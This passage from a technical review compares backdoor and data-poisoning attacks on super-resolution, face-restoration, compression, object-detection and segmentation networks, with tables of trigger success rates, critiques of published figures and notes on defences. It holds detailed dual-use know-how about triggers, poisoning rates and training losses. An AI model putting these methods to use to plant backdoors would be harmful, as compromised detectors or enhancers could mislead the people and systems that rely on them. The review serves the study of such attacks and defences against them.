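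The poisoning still harmed TTSR. On Manga109, a set of comic pages, clean output quality fell from 35.1 dB to between 25.5 and 31.3 dB. The attacker would gain almost nothing from leaving the victim with a worse network. The TTSR results for the patch on CUFED5, the blend on CUFED5 and the blend on Urban100 have identical PSNR and SSIM, so at least one is probably a copying error.

The warp produced good copies of the target on MASA-SR, but clean output quality fell from 29.1 to 15.4 dB on Manga109 and from 25.4 to 18.6 dB on Urban100. A likely reason is that clean references activated the backdoor. False activations on about 57% of the Manga109 images and 38% of the Urban100 images would explain both the PSNR and the SSIM, assuming that an accidental copy of the target scores as badly against the correct picture as the colour trigger's outputs scored against the target. These two sets have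 no separate references, so Yang and colleagues used each image as its own reference. On CUFED5, which has real references, the warp lowered PSNR by only about 1 dB.

### Why the colour shift failed

Yang and colleagues suspect that the colour trigger failed because of colour augmentation. MASA-SR's training randomly changes the brightness, colour and contrast of its images, which should make a uniform shift a less reliable sign of the trigger.

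The filter also recolours the image, yet it was the best trigger on the same network. Augmentation could still explain the difference, because a uniform shift looks much like ordinary augmentation. A filter can treat shadows and highlights differently, which a random change of brightness rarely does. But colour augmentation only weakened the colour trigger on classifiers, so it would have to be far more damaging here. Training MASA-SR without augmentation would settle whether it is the cause, but Yang and colleagues report no such run. Results on TTSR cannot settle it either, because every trigger failed on that network.

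Adding more poisoned data did not make the colour shift effective. Yang and colleagues tested poisoning rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% on MASA-SR, and the colour trigger's results hardly changed above 20%. The other attacks worked at 10% and improved as the rate rose, though clean quality fell somewhat.

They also say that their attacker needs no control over training. Whether that holds depends on how they compute the loss, which they write as the loss on clean examples plus the loss on poisoned ones. If each part is a sum over its examples, ordinary training on the poisoned dataset gives the same result. If each part is an average, a poisoned example at a 20% poisoning rate counts four times as much as a clean one, and only someone who runs the training can arrange that.

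Attackers can also exploit the reference without a backdoor. *RefSR-Adv* (2026) adds a small computed perturbation to the reference given to a normally trained network, which severely degrades the network's output.

### Disguising the training targets

*BadSR* replaces the conspicuous fixed target image with a disguised target for each poisoned pair. The attack starts from the correct high-resolution picture y and looks for a slightly altered version y′ that a neural network would find similar to the target image t:

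minimise ‖f(y′) − f(t)‖², with ‖y′ − y‖ ≤ ε

Here f extracts features with a substitute super-resolution network, and ε limits how much the picture can change. The search takes 50 steps, or about 18 seconds per image. y′ should look like the original photograph to a person, but a super-resolution network that trains on many such pictures learns to add the hidden features whenever its input contains the trigger.

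The disguised targets are much closer to the correct pictures than unrelated targets like those of Jiang and colleagues. Their PSNR is 28.97 dB and their SSIM is 0.69, compared with 5.25 dB and 0.10 for the unrelated targets. The typical error falls from about 139 brightness levels to 9. *BadSR* describes the disguised pictures as almost identical to the originals, but an SSIM of 0.69 is low for that claim, and the paper includes no test with human viewers. An error of 9 levels could look like grain on a smooth sky.

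A larger ε makes the disguise worse and helps the attack only slightly. On LIIF, one of the five networks tested, quadrupling ε raised the success rate from 85.7% to 88.9% but lowered the SSIM of the training targets to 0.34.

### Old triggers with disguised targets

*BadSR* assumes that the attacker supplies data and knows nothing about the victim's network. At a poisoning rate of 10%, it combined the disguised targets with four of the six standard triggers, the warp, and the universal perturbation that Jiang and colleagues optimised for image-to-image networks. It also introduced a new trigger, noise optimised to increase a substitute network's error. It did not use photo filters or Gaussian noise as triggers.

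The table averages the published results over five networks (EDSR, RCAN, ESRGAN, SwinIR and LIIF) and three test sets for each measure. The last column is the drop in PSNR on clean images compared with an unpoisoned network:

| Trigger | Average success rate | Range | Loss on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 84.7% | 79.7–89.8% | 0.42 dB |
| Blend | 84.0% | 78.3–90.2% | 0.17 dB |
| Reflection | 79.2% | 73.5–85.5% | 1.06 dB |
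| Universal perturbation | 74.1% | 68.1–80.1% | 1.25 dB |
| Colour | 69.1% | 63.2–75.2% | 0.24 dB |
| Warp | 57.3% | 48.7–67.9% | 0.25 dB |
| *BadSR*'s own | 86.3% | 80.9–90.1% | 0.10 dB |

The patch and the blend, the two oldest triggers, did almost as well as the new one. They may even outperform it if the attacker chooses the poisoned images in the same way. *BadSR* selects images that produce large changes in the network's parameters, using a genetic algorithm that repeatedly recombines the best subsets. With randomly chosen images, its trigger's success rate on LIIF fell from 85.7% to 80.1%, below the patch's 84.7% on the same network and dataset. If the patch was also tested with randomly chosen images, the selection method accounts for the new trigger's lead there. Selection matters most when poisoned data is scarce. At a poisoning rate of 5%, it raised the success rate from 50.4%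 to 68.4%.

The new trigger's clearer advantage is in clean quality, which it reduced by only 0.10 dB. Even the largest average loss in the table, 1.25 dB, is small compared with the damage poisoning did to TTSR.

These results are unusually regular for separately trained networks. On the DIV2K test images, for example, the universal perturbation lowered clean quality by 1.29 or 1.30 dB on all five networks, although their designs differ widely. The four weaker triggers also rank in the same order in all 15 combinations of network and test set. Jiang and colleagues' results varied far more between networks.

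### What counts as a success in *BadSR*

*BadSR* trained a ResNet-50 classifier to recognise whether an output contains the target image's features, because the triggered output still looks like the photograph and comparing it directly with the target would be useless. The success rate is the share of triggered outputs in which the classifier detects those features.

The classifier was right on 92.42% of its test images, so a gap of one or two points between triggers means little. Every clean network had a success rate of exactly 0%. If that was actually measured, the classifier almost never mistakes an ordinary image for a target, and most of its errors must be targets it fails to recognize. If its test set had equal numbers of target and ordinary images, it would miss about 15% of the targets, and a perfect attack would score only about 85%. Several attacks scored higher, so either the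 test set was unbalanced or the classifier made different errors on the networks' real outputs.

An attack can pass this test without its output doing any harm, so *BadSR* also gave the enlarged images to ordinary classifiers and object detectors, though only for its own trigger and not the old ones. The attack succeeded 67% to 79% of the time on CIFAR-10 classifiers and 62% to 70% of the time on detectors, with any wrong answer counted as a success. Part of this success rate is ordinary error, because the classifiers already misjudged 11% to 17% of clean images that had passed through a backdoored network.

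### Compression before training

*BadSR* tested two defences, again only with its own trigger. Reducing the number of brightness levels left the attack success rate at 70% or more on every network. JPEG compression lowered the success rate gradually as image quality fell, with a steep drop on ESRGAN.

Both tests processed the small images in the poisoned dataset before training, so the network could learn whatever remained of the trigger after compression. The attack is harder when the network has learned an intact trigger and the images are compressed only after training. For classifiers, *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* found that removing fine detail from the test images alone greatly reduced the success of invisible triggers. *BadSR*'s results therefore apply more to a developer who compresses a downloaded dataset than to a user who compresses each image before enlarging it.

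Super-resolution can also serve as a defence. *Lite-BD* (2026) shrinks each image sent to a classifier by a random factor, then enlarges it with a ready-made super-resolution network, either Real-ESRGAN or SwinIR, to rebuild it without the trigger. SwinIR is one of the five designs that *BadSR* attacked, so a defender who downloads such a network has to trust its provider.

### Blurred faces as the target

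Face restoration turns a blurred, noisy or heavily compressed portrait into a sharp one. *AS-FIBA* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2024) trains a backdoored network to output a blurred face when the input contains the trigger. It makes this target by shrinking the poor input to a tenth of its size and enlarging it again. The result looks like an ordinary failure, so a user would probably blame the photograph.

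Their comparison contains none of the six standard triggers. It covers three invisible triggers from earlier work and a new one:

- WaNet's slight geometric warp
- ISSBA, which uses a neural network to hide a different pattern in each image
- FIBA, which mixes the low frequencies (broad light and dark areas) of a second picture into the image
- AS-FIBA, in which a neural network decides which frequencies of the second picture to add

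The attacker controls training. The loss gives a weight of 0.75 to restoring clean faces, 0.125 to the backdoor, and 0.125 to restoring faces that carry a pattern from some other picture. The third term trains the network to respond only to the chosen trigger.

To decide whether an attack worked, Song and colleagues measured the output's LPIPS distance to the blurred face and to a clean network's restoration. If the blurred face was at least as close, they counted a success. These are the average success rates over three sets of real photographs:

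| Network | Warp | ISSBA | FIBA | AS-FIBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQFR | 95.3% | 95.7% | 96.0% | 95.8% |
| GFP-GAN | 65.3% | 99.1% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| CodeFormer | 92.1% | 96.9% | 88.4% | 82.7% |
| HiFaceGAN | 73.4% | 97.6% | 83.1% | 89.4% |
| RestoreFormer | 13.0% | 98.8% | 100.0% | 98.3% |
| GPEN | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 24.2% |
| Average | 56.9% | 81.8% | 77.9% | 81.7% |

The warp was again unreliable. It succeeded almost completely on VQFR but failed almost completely on GPEN and RestoreFormer. No trigger worked well on GPEN, so the choice of network mattered at least as much as the choice among the other three triggers.

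AS-FIBA's near-tie with ISSBA depends on one doubtful number. Its average on GPEN includes a success rate of 56.00% on a set of children's portraits. Every other rate on that set is a multiple of 1/180, as it should be with 180 photographs, but 56.00% is not. The decimal point may be in the wrong place, and the correct figure may be 0.56%, or one photograph in 180. AS-FIBA's overall average would then be 78.6%, about the same as FIBA's and three points below ISSBA's.

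Song and colleagues considered random noise and visible marks as triggers but rejected them. Such a trigger would be easy to hide because the inputs are already degraded, but they argue that it would teach the network to fail on unfamiliar kinds of damage, so the network would also blur ordinary bad photographs. The argument is plausible for Gaussian noise, which badly damaged clean output on some of Jiang and colleagues' denoisers, but nobody has tested it on faces.

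Attack success is also easy to overstate when the target output is a blurred face. Song and colleagues tried to remove the backdoor from HiFaceGAN by deleting neurons. After they deleted 70% to 80% of them, the network could no longer restore any face, but the measured attack success rate rose because a broken network also produces blurred faces.

### Learned image compression

JPEG follows fixed rules, but a newer kind of compression trains an encoder network to turn an image into a short code and a decoder network to rebuild it. Poisoning the training data is a poor way to attack such a system. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Image Compression via Adaptive Frequency Trigger* (2023) points out that the input is also the correct output, so there is no separate label to change. Training on an image with a trigger would only teach the network to reproduce the trigger.

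Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Robust and Transferable Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Image Compression*, therefore assumed an attacker who fine-tunes a finished encoder and offers it for download. One attack makes the compressed file much larger, and another ruins the rebuilt picture. They compared their optimised trigger, which alters the image's frequencies, with a white patch and a Hello Kitty blend. The table gives the file size in bits per pixel for the first attack, where higher means more successful, and the PSNR of the rebuilt picture for the second, where lower does. Each figure is an average over several quality settings:

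| Network | Size: patch | Size: blend | Size: optimised | PSNR: patch | PSNR: blend | PSNR: optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AE-Hyperprior | 1.2 | 0.7 | 6.2 | 19.7 | 33.0 | 5.6 |
| Cheng-Anchor | 1.6 | 2.9 | 11.2 | 15.0 | 29.8 | 6.2 |
| STF | 25.8 | 0.8 | 44.0 | 14.4 | 32.2 | 5.9 |
| CDC | 21.1 | 20.8 | 30.1 | 5.5 | 15.7 | 5.1 |
| HiFiC | 5.0 | 0.8 | 27.0 | – | – | – |

(For HiFiC, they measured picture quality with LPIPS, and both old triggers did little damage.)

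Yu and colleagues write that the patch and the blend almost completely failed to enlarge the files. That is fair for the blend on four of the five networks, but not for the patch. On STF, the patch made the compressed file larger than the uncompressed original, which takes 24 bits per pixel. The patch also ruined the reconstructed image on four networks, though on most of them it did less damage than the optimised trigger.

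The two old triggers had very different strengths. Yu and colleagues set the blend ratio at 1%, which changes no pixel by more than 2.55 levels, to make the blend about as faint as their own trigger, but they did not weaken the patch. They also repeated each trigger across images larger than the 256 × 256 training size, so a 768 × 512 test photograph carried six patches. Because the blend was nearly invisible, its failure does not show that the 10% version, which worked well on denoisers, would also fail here.

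### Radio noise, rain and blur

A trigger similar to Gaussian noise has been used in wireless transmission, where an encoder sends a coded picture by radio and a decoder rebuilds it. In *A Channel-Triggered Backdoor Attack on Wireless Semantic Image Reconstruction* (2025), the decoder outputs a fixed target image when noise in the radio channel exceeds a threshold. In one demonstration, the noise had about 30 times the signal's power when the backdoor was triggered and a thirtieth of it in normal use. The strength of fresh noise is also the trigger in Miah and colleagues' *NoiseAttack*, but the gap between "on" and "off" was far smaller there.

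No test of the six triggers on deblurring or rain removal appears to have been published. Existing attacks on these tasks compute a perturbation against a normally trained network. *On Adversarial Robustness of Deep Image Deblurring* (2022) pushed deblurring networks towards an output in which a speed limit sign read 90 instead of 30, and *Towards Robust Rain Removal Against Adversarial Attacks* (2022) also used perturbations to degrade the output of rain-removal networks. Both papers show that altering the input can change what these networks produce, but they don't show whether training on poisoned data would make the networks respond to a white square.

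*The Double-Edged Sword of Data-Driven Super-Resolution* (2026) uses no trigger, so the attacker does not need to alter the input image. It trains a super-resolution network whose output looks normal but makes a downstream classifier give a wrong answer chosen by the attacker.

### Why the rankings disagree

The same triggers ranked very differently across tests. The filter was the best trigger on MASA-SR but had the lowest average target similarity of the six in Jiang and colleagues' super-resolution tests with PCGrad. The warp ranked second on MASA-SR and last in *BadSR*. The patch was second to last on MASA-SR but the best of the old triggers in *BadSR*.

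The trigger's location is probably part of the reason. A reference-based network takes texture from the parts of the reference that match the small image. A white square in the corner may match nothing, in which case the network is unlikely to use it, whereas a filter or a warp alters every part the network might use. In *BadSR*, the trigger is in the small image itself, which the network always uses. That image is only 32 × 32 pixels, so a slight warp displaces little detail, while a white square stands out as clearly as it does on CIFAR-10.

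The training targets and success measures differ even more. *BadRefSR* tests whether the output is a copy of one particular photograph, while *BadSR* tests whether a classifier finds that photograph's features in an output that looks normal. A perfect *BadSR* output would score about as badly on *BadRefSR*'s measure as an ordinary enlargement, so the patch's 85% in *BadSR* can't be compared directly with its 22 dB on MASA-SR. Adding faint features to a photograph may also be easier to learn than replacing it, which could help explain why even the colour shift succeeded more than 60% of the time in *BadSR*.

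The universal perturbation is probably the trigger that depends most on control over training. It ranked first in Jiang and colleagues' tests when they computed it from the network under attack and balanced the two losses during training. In *BadSR*, where the attacker could do neither, it scored more than ten points below a plain white patch and damaged clean images more than any other trigger.

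## The triggers on object detection and segmentation

An object detector finds and names the objects in an image. It outputs a list in which each entry has a class, a rectangular box and a confidence score between 0 and 1. For a photograph of a street, the list might contain a person with a confidence of 0.94 and two cars with confidences of 0.88 and 0.61.

Testers compare a predicted box with the correct one by computing their intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes of 100 × 100 pixels line up except that one is shifted 20 pixels sideways, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. A predicted box usually counts as correct if it has the right class and an IoU above 0.5.

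Average precision (AP) summarises a detector's performance on one class. Lowering the confidence threshold lets the detector find more of the real objects but also adds false detections. AP is the area under the curve that plots precision (the share of reported boxes that are correct) against recall (the share of real objects found) as the threshold changes. The mean AP over all classes, mAP, is the usual measure of clean performance.

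A backdoor can interfere with any part of this output. Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *BadDet*, distinguished four effects:

- a false object, such as a person reported where there is only a trigger
- a changed class for an object that carries the trigger
- a changed class for every object in the image, from a single trigger
- a vanished object, which the detector no longer reports

### Stickers on traffic signs

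Of these attacks, the one that changes an object's class appeared first, in the traffic-sign experiment from the original backdoor paper. Gu and colleagues used Faster R-CNN, a detector that proposes boxes that might contain an object and then classifies the contents of each. They trained it on 8,612 images of American roads to recognise stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs.

The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed at the bottom of the sign. The dataset includes a bounding box for every sign, so the researchers could scale the sticker to the sign, but they could not match the sign's angle. The sticker therefore varied in size from image to image but stayed in the same place on the sign. The paper does not give the poisoning rate.

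In the main attack, they relabelled stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs:

| Sticker | Stop signs read as speed limits | Accuracy, all clean signs | Accuracy, clean speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (normal detector) | – | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% | 82.9% |
| Bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% | 76.3% |
| Flower | 93.7% | 90.2% | 84.7% |

The yellow square and the flower lowered the detector's accuracy on clean signs by less than 1%, the figure often quoted, but the bomb lowered it by 2.9 percentage points. All three stickers also lowered the detector's accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, by between 3.6 and 12 points.

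A second attack gave each stickered sign a random wrong label. With the yellow square, accuracy on stickered signs fell to 1.3%. The normal detector scored 82.0% on stickered signs and 90.0% on clean ones, so the sticker lowers accuracy somewhat by itself, but the backdoor causes nearly all of the drop.

Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector reported a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This was only one photograph, and later work has been less favourable to the attacker. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Doan and colleagues in which detectors trained with digital triggers responded less well to physical ones.

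The sign attack resembles an attack on a classifier, because it changes only the class, not the box. The results are also classification accuracies, so they don't show whether the sticker affected the detector's ability to find the sign.

### Retraining on Swedish signs

Gu and colleagues then imagined a user who downloads the backdoored detector for American signs and adapts it to five classes of Swedish signs. The user keeps the convolutional layers, which extract image features, and trains the three final layers from scratch on clean Swedish data.

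This removes the original link between the sticker and a class, but not the part of the network that detects the sticker. In the last convolutional layer, they found three groups of neurons that were active only when the sticker was present, and these still responded to it after retraining. An attacker who controls the model can make the effect stronger by multiplying the input weights of these neurons by a factor k before publishing it:

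| Detector after retraining | Accuracy, clean signs | Accuracy, signs with sticker |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored, k = 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Backdoored, k = 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The paper's main reported result, a 25% drop, matches k = 20, where accuracy on stickered signs was 25 points below the normal detector's. Without the multiplication, it was only 8.6 points below. The attacker also loses control over which wrong answer the retrained detector gives for stickered signs.

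### One chessboard, four attacks

Chan and colleagues tested all four effects with an attacker who publishes a poisoned dataset but has no control over training. Their trigger is a translucent patch, made by mixing a small chessboard pattern half and half with the pixels underneath. The target class is always "person".

The attacks differ in where the patch goes and how the annotations change. To create a false object, the attacker puts the patch at a random point and adds a box labelled "person" around it. To change the class of individual objects, the attacker puts a patch in the top left corner of each object's box and relabels the object. To change the class of every object in an image, the attacker puts a single patch in the top left corner of the image and relabels all the objects. To make the detector miss people, the attacker puts a patch on each person and deletes that person's box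 from the annotations.

They attacked Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, which predicts all its boxes in a single pass. The training images came from Pascal VOC and COCO, two public collections of everyday scenes. These are the attack success rates:

| Effect | Poisoning rate | Patch, pixels | Faster R-CNN, VOC | Faster R-CNN, COCO | YOLOv3, VOC | YOLOv3, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False object | 10% | 9 × 9 | 98.1% | 95.4% | 98.3% | 95.8% |
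| Changed class, one object | 30% | 29 × 29 | 88.2% | 62.8% | 75.7% | 59.4% |
| Changed class, whole image | 30% | 49 × 49 | 61.5% | 47.4% | 75.7% | 48.5% |
| Vanished object | 20% | 29 × 29 | 67.3% | 80.0% | 55.3% | 57.4% |

The false object was the easiest to produce, even though it used the smallest patch and the least poisoned data. A 9 × 9 pixel square covers only about 0.04% of a 500 × 375 photograph, compared with almost 1% for a 3 × 3 square on a CIFAR-10 image. But the detector only has to learn to label the chessboard pattern as a person. The false people had an average confidence above 0.95.

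Changing every object with one patch was harder, probably because the patch may be far from the objects it is supposed to affect. The second of the two identical 75.7% values for YOLOv3 is probably a copying error. Chan and colleagues write that the image-wide attack always had the lower success rate, and its AP for the false "person" labels was also lower, at 53.0% against 70.5%.

The rates on COCO are lower partly because it has many small objects that the detectors miss with or without a trigger, and the test counts each miss as a failed change of class.

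For vanished objects, AP shows the damage more fully than the success rate does. The table gives the AP for "person", measured against the correct annotations:

| Detector and data | AP, clean images | AP, triggered images |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 76.6% | 27.1% |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 56.8% | 11.2% |
| YOLOv3, VOC | 76.8% | 51.0% |
| YOLOv3, COCO | 75.3% | 32.1% |

A patch can also hide a person from a detector by covering part of them. To rule this out, Chan and colleagues tested clean detectors on images with the same patches, and fewer than 5% of the people disappeared from the detections.

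The reported loss of clean performance was under 10% for every attack. The loss seems to grow with the amount of poisoned data. On VOC, the backdoored YOLOv3 had a clean mAP of 78.7% with the false-object attack, which poisoned 10% of the images, and 73.2% with the image-wide attack, which poisoned 30%.

### Changing the patch, and retraining the detector

Chan and colleagues varied the trigger's size, strength and position. Larger patches helped to create false objects and to hide real ones. A 5 × 5 patch could still change the class of one object with a decent success rate. Lowering the patch's opacity from 50% to 10% made little difference to the attacks, though they don't extend that conclusion to the vanishing attack. Pictures of a Pokéball, the sun and a watermelon worked about as well as the chessboard.

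Randomizing the patch's position also made little difference. The success rate for changing one object's class was 88.3% with the patch at a random position inside the box and 88.2% with it in the corner. Classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with the square always in one place were far more sensitive to its position, but Chan and colleagues used random positions in both training and testing.

The choice of target class affected the vanishing attack most. Its success rate on Faster R-CNN fell from 67.3% to 37.2% when the target class was "sheep" instead of "person". Sheep are much rarer in the dataset, so the poisoning rate was only 1%, and the drop may be due more to the shortage of poisoned examples than to the class itself.

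Some of the backdoors survived fine-tuning much better than others. After Chan and colleagues fine-tuned the COCO detectors on clean VOC images, the false-object attack still succeeded more than 92% of the time, and the vanishing attack succeeded 63.0% of the time on Faster R-CNN and 50.9% on YOLOv3. The success rates of the two class-changing attacks fell to between 13.9% and 18.1%. They suggest this is because the two datasets define some classes differently. For example, VOC's "tv" class includes computers and laptops, and only 5% of the objects in it still changed to "person", compared with 38% of cars. Their claim that fine-tuning cannot remove the backdoor is therefore fair for two of the four attacks.

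BadDet also found that the overlay test STRIP did poorly on detectors. When it wrongly rejected 5% of clean images, it still accepted at least 30% of triggered ones. The paper's own defence, Detector Cleanse, overlays 100 clean samples, one at a time, inside each predicted box and measures how evenly the detector spreads its prediction across the classes. It flags the image as suspicious if the average is unusually low or high. The average is low when a patch that changes an object's class keeps the prediction fixed, and high when a patch that hides an object makes the prediction uncertain.

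At its best setting, Detector Cleanse judged between 88.6% and 91.3% of images correctly for three of the attacks. The published error rates probably understate how many triggered images it misses. For false objects, the 6.3% rate for missed triggers, the 2.4% rate for false alarms and the 91.3% accuracy add up to exactly 100%, so the error rates appear to be shares of all 1,000 test images. Only 500 of those images had triggers, so the miss rate among them would be 12.6%.

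### When the original object is still there

A detector can report the same object twice, under two classes. The attack success rate in *BadDet* counts a car as a success if the detector reports it as a person, even if it also reports the car. Dunnett and colleagues therefore measured how often the original class survived. They repeated the attack on COCO with three detectors, including FCOS, another single-pass design, and DINO, which is based on a transformer:

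| Detector | Reported as the target class | Still reported as the original class |
|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 99.5% | 75.9% |
| Faster R-CNN | 99.5% | 44.7% |
| DINO | 99.3% | 58.3% |

A detector that reports a false object may also report the real one, and how much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A falsely detected person may make a car brake either way. But if the attacker wants the car to run a stop sign, the attack may fail when the detector reports both the stop sign and a false speed limit sign.

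The success rates here are also much higher than the original 62.8% for Faster R-CNN on COCO, probably partly because of the patch size. Dunnett and colleagues describe the *BadDet* trigger as scaled to each object, whereas Chan and colleagues give fixed sizes in pixels. A scaled patch fits on small objects, which a fixed patch of 29 × 29 pixels could cover completely. The two groups may also have differed in how they counted objects that the detector misses even without the trigger.

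### Making any object vanish

The vanishing attack in *BadDet* affects only one class. *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection* (2022), by Luo and colleagues, extended it to objects of every class, again by poisoning only the data. The attacker puts the trigger on randomly chosen objects and sets the height and width of their boxes to zero.

Luo and colleagues judged success by the fall in mAP on triggered images. Dunnett and colleagues argue that this is misleading, because mAP also falls when a detector reports an object twice or puts boxes in the wrong place. In the outputs, they found many duplicate detections and "phantom" boxes near the objects that were supposed to disappear. They think the zero-size boxes in the training data caused these errors.

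They instead counted how many triggered objects actually vanished, and compared several versions of the attack. One variant deletes the boxes instead of shrinking them. Another attack, Align, which Cheng, Hu and Cheng introduced in 2023, leaves the annotations alone and puts triggers in the background of training images, so that the detector learns to treat anything with a trigger as background. The success rates on COCO were:

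| Method | FCOS | Faster R-CNN | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes shrunk to zero (Luo and colleagues) | 28.7% | 44.4% | 97.9% |
| Boxes deleted | 35.1% | 39.7% | 97.4% |
| Background triggers, one size (Align) | 33.4% | 38.2% | 32.2% |
| Background triggers, random sizes | 55.2% | 61.9% | 79.9% |
| Penalty during training (*BadDet+*) | 97.0% | 98.5% | 97.6% |

Using several trigger sizes made Align far more effective, at least when trigger size also varied at test time. Size is a bigger problem for detectors than for classifiers because the same object can fill the image or occupy only a few pixels.

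Shrinking the boxes to zero cut the clean mAP of Faster R-CNN from 37.0 to 20.4, while deleting them cut it only to 36.6. Every method in the table lowered DINO's clean mAP by at least about 6 points, and deleting the boxes lowered it by more than 12.

The last row is the attack that Dunnett and colleagues propose, which needs control over training. Whenever a predicted box overlaps a triggered object closely enough, they add a penalty to the loss:

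penalty = −log(1 − σ(z − τ))

Here z is the detector's raw score for the object's original class, τ is a threshold, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The penalty is about 0.05 for a score 3 points below the threshold and about 3.05 for a score 3 points above it. Training therefore lowers the original class's score whenever the trigger is present. The detector learns to report the object as whatever new class the annotations give it, or to miss the object if they give it none. In the previous test, the same penalty reduced the share of objects still reported as their original class to about 3% or less.

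Dunnett and colleagues conclude from these results that poisoned data alone is an unreliable way to attack a detector. That conclusion is fair for Faster R-CNN and FCOS, but two of the simplest data-only methods hid more than 97% of objects from DINO.

Attackers also have to handle changes in viewpoint. *DETOUR* (2026) presents another attack on detectors and compares earlier attacks on criteria that include whether the trigger works from several views and at any position in the image.

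### Noise on a detector

All of the detector attacks so far use patches or physical objects. NoiseAttack, by Miah and colleagues, instead uses Gaussian noise, and the strength of the noise determines the target class. They also tested it on the medium-sized YOLOv5 with 20 of COCO's classes.

They kept the weaker noise at σ = 5 brightness levels and varied the stronger one:

| Noise strengths | Average success rate | Wrong one of the two targets | Clean performance |
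|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 10 | 93.0% | 2.9% | 70.7% |
| 5 and 15 | 94.2% | 1.2% | 70.7% |
| 5 and 20 | 94.8% | 1.2% | 70.5% |

The first row uses the same strengths as most of the classifier tests and has about the same success rate. This is the clearest case of a whole-image trigger working on a detector without a change in strength. A wider gap between the two strengths helped only slightly.

Miah and colleagues tested their noise trigger on one detector and did not report the clean performance of an unpoisoned model, so it is unclear how much the backdoor reduced performance on clean images. Their table also uses "clean accuracy", a term from classification, with no explanation of how it applies to bounding boxes. They compared the noise with patch and blended triggers only on classifiers.

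### Fooling a clean detector through its input

An attacker can also leave the detector unchanged and put the backdoor in a network that processes its input. Jiang and colleagues did this with denoisers, using the same method as in their attack on clean classifiers. When an image contains the trigger, the backdoored denoiser adds a faint perturbation computed to make a specific YOLOv3 detector report objects that are not there.

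They tested three other YOLOv3 detectors, which differ in the network that extracts the features. Nobody had tampered with these detectors, and the attacker did not need to know anything about them. *BadSR* ran a similar test with its backdoored super-resolution networks, although the features hidden in their outputs were not computed to fool a detector. Both studies used Pascal VOC images. The table averages each study's success rates over its five upstream networks:

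| Features from | Backdoored denoiser | Same, adversarially trained detector | Backdoored super-resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetv2 | 83.4% | 58.8% | 64.3% |
| Darknet53 | 80.3% | 53.5% | 68.4% |
| EfficientNet | 70.0% | 47.4% | 66.2% |

Individual results for the denoisers ranged from 68.0% to 87.2%. On clean images, the backdoored denoisers lowered the detectors' mAP by at most 3.8 points, and the ESRGAN denoiser raised it by about 2 points. The super-resolution networks lowered it by 1.4 to 2.1 points.

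Adversarial training of the detectors reduced the denoisers' success rate by more than 20 points but lowered mAP by about 3.1%. It helped detectors less than it had helped classifiers.

Ordinary errors probably account for part of these success rates too, but neither study reports how often the detectors fail on the same images without the backdoor. If a detector handles each object correctly 85% of the time, it will make at least one mistake on about 39% of three-object images with no attack. The backdoor's effect may therefore be much smaller than the success rates suggest.

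Both studies used optimised triggers, so their results don't show that the six classifier triggers would work here. One of these older triggers could work in principle, because it only has to activate the upstream network, whose output then fools the detector. All six made denoisers produce a picture of a bug, but nobody has reported using them to produce the faint perturbations that fool a detector.

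### Four triggers without detector results

Only two of the six standard triggers have results on a backdoored detector in the studies above:

| Trigger | Tested on a detector? | Changes from the classifier version |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Yes, in several studies | Scaled to the object or set to a new size, placed on each object, sometimes translucent |
| Gaussian noise | Yes, on YOLOv5 | Same strengths in one test, a wider gap in two others |
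| Blend over the whole image | No | – |
| Reflection | No | – |
| Colour shift | No | – |
| Photo filter | No | – |

The *BadDet* chessboard trigger uses the blend formula only over a small area, so its success does not show that a faint picture blended over the whole image would work. Chan and colleagues chose a visible pattern to provide simple baselines in line with the best-known classifier attacks.

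Abbasi and colleagues list many other triggers for detectors, including T-shirts, flower stickers, cargo bags, exercise balls, invisible patterns and changes in temperature. Their list does not include reflections, uniform colour shifts or photo filters, though these may have been tested on detectors elsewhere. None of the studies discussed here compares the patch with the other classic triggers on the same detector, so they give no basis for ranking the triggers.

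### Segmentation: a label for every pixel

A semantic segmentation network assigns every pixel a class, such as "road", "person" or "sky". For a 512 × 512 image, it outputs a map of 262,144 labels. Clean performance is usually measured by mean IoU (intersection over union), which compares the predicted and correct areas for each class and averages the results.

The annotation in segmentation is also a map, so an attacker can change part of it and leave the rest correct. In their survey, Abbasi and colleagues describe an early attack of this kind, which Li and colleagues published in 2021 as a "hidden backdoor". It relabels only the pixels of a chosen kind of object. For example, the attacker could relabel every person as "road" and leave the buildings, cars and sky unchanged. Changing so little of the map should help preserve ordinary performance.

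The survey reports that this attack had a low success rate and produced results that did not fit their surroundings. One plausible reason is that a segmentation network uses the area around a pixel to decide its class. If the pavement, shadow and rest of the scene suggest a person, the backdoor has to override that evidence at every pixel of the person's outline.

The Object-Free Backdoor Attack (Mao and colleagues, 2023) lets the attacker choose the class to attack and the trigger's position at inference time, but the trigger has to be a digital mark on the object itself. This is difficult in the real world, because the attacker may be unable to mark someone else's car or a pedestrian.

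The Influencer Backdoor Attack (Lan and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by placing a small, natural-looking trigger away from the object it affects. A sign on a wall could change the label of a car on the road. The network must connect a trigger in one place with pixels in another, much as a detector must when one patch changes every object in the image. To encourage this, the attack uses nearest neighbour injection and pixel random labelling, which make the network rely more on the wider context. Abbasi and colleagues consider its triggers still conspicuous and easy to detect.

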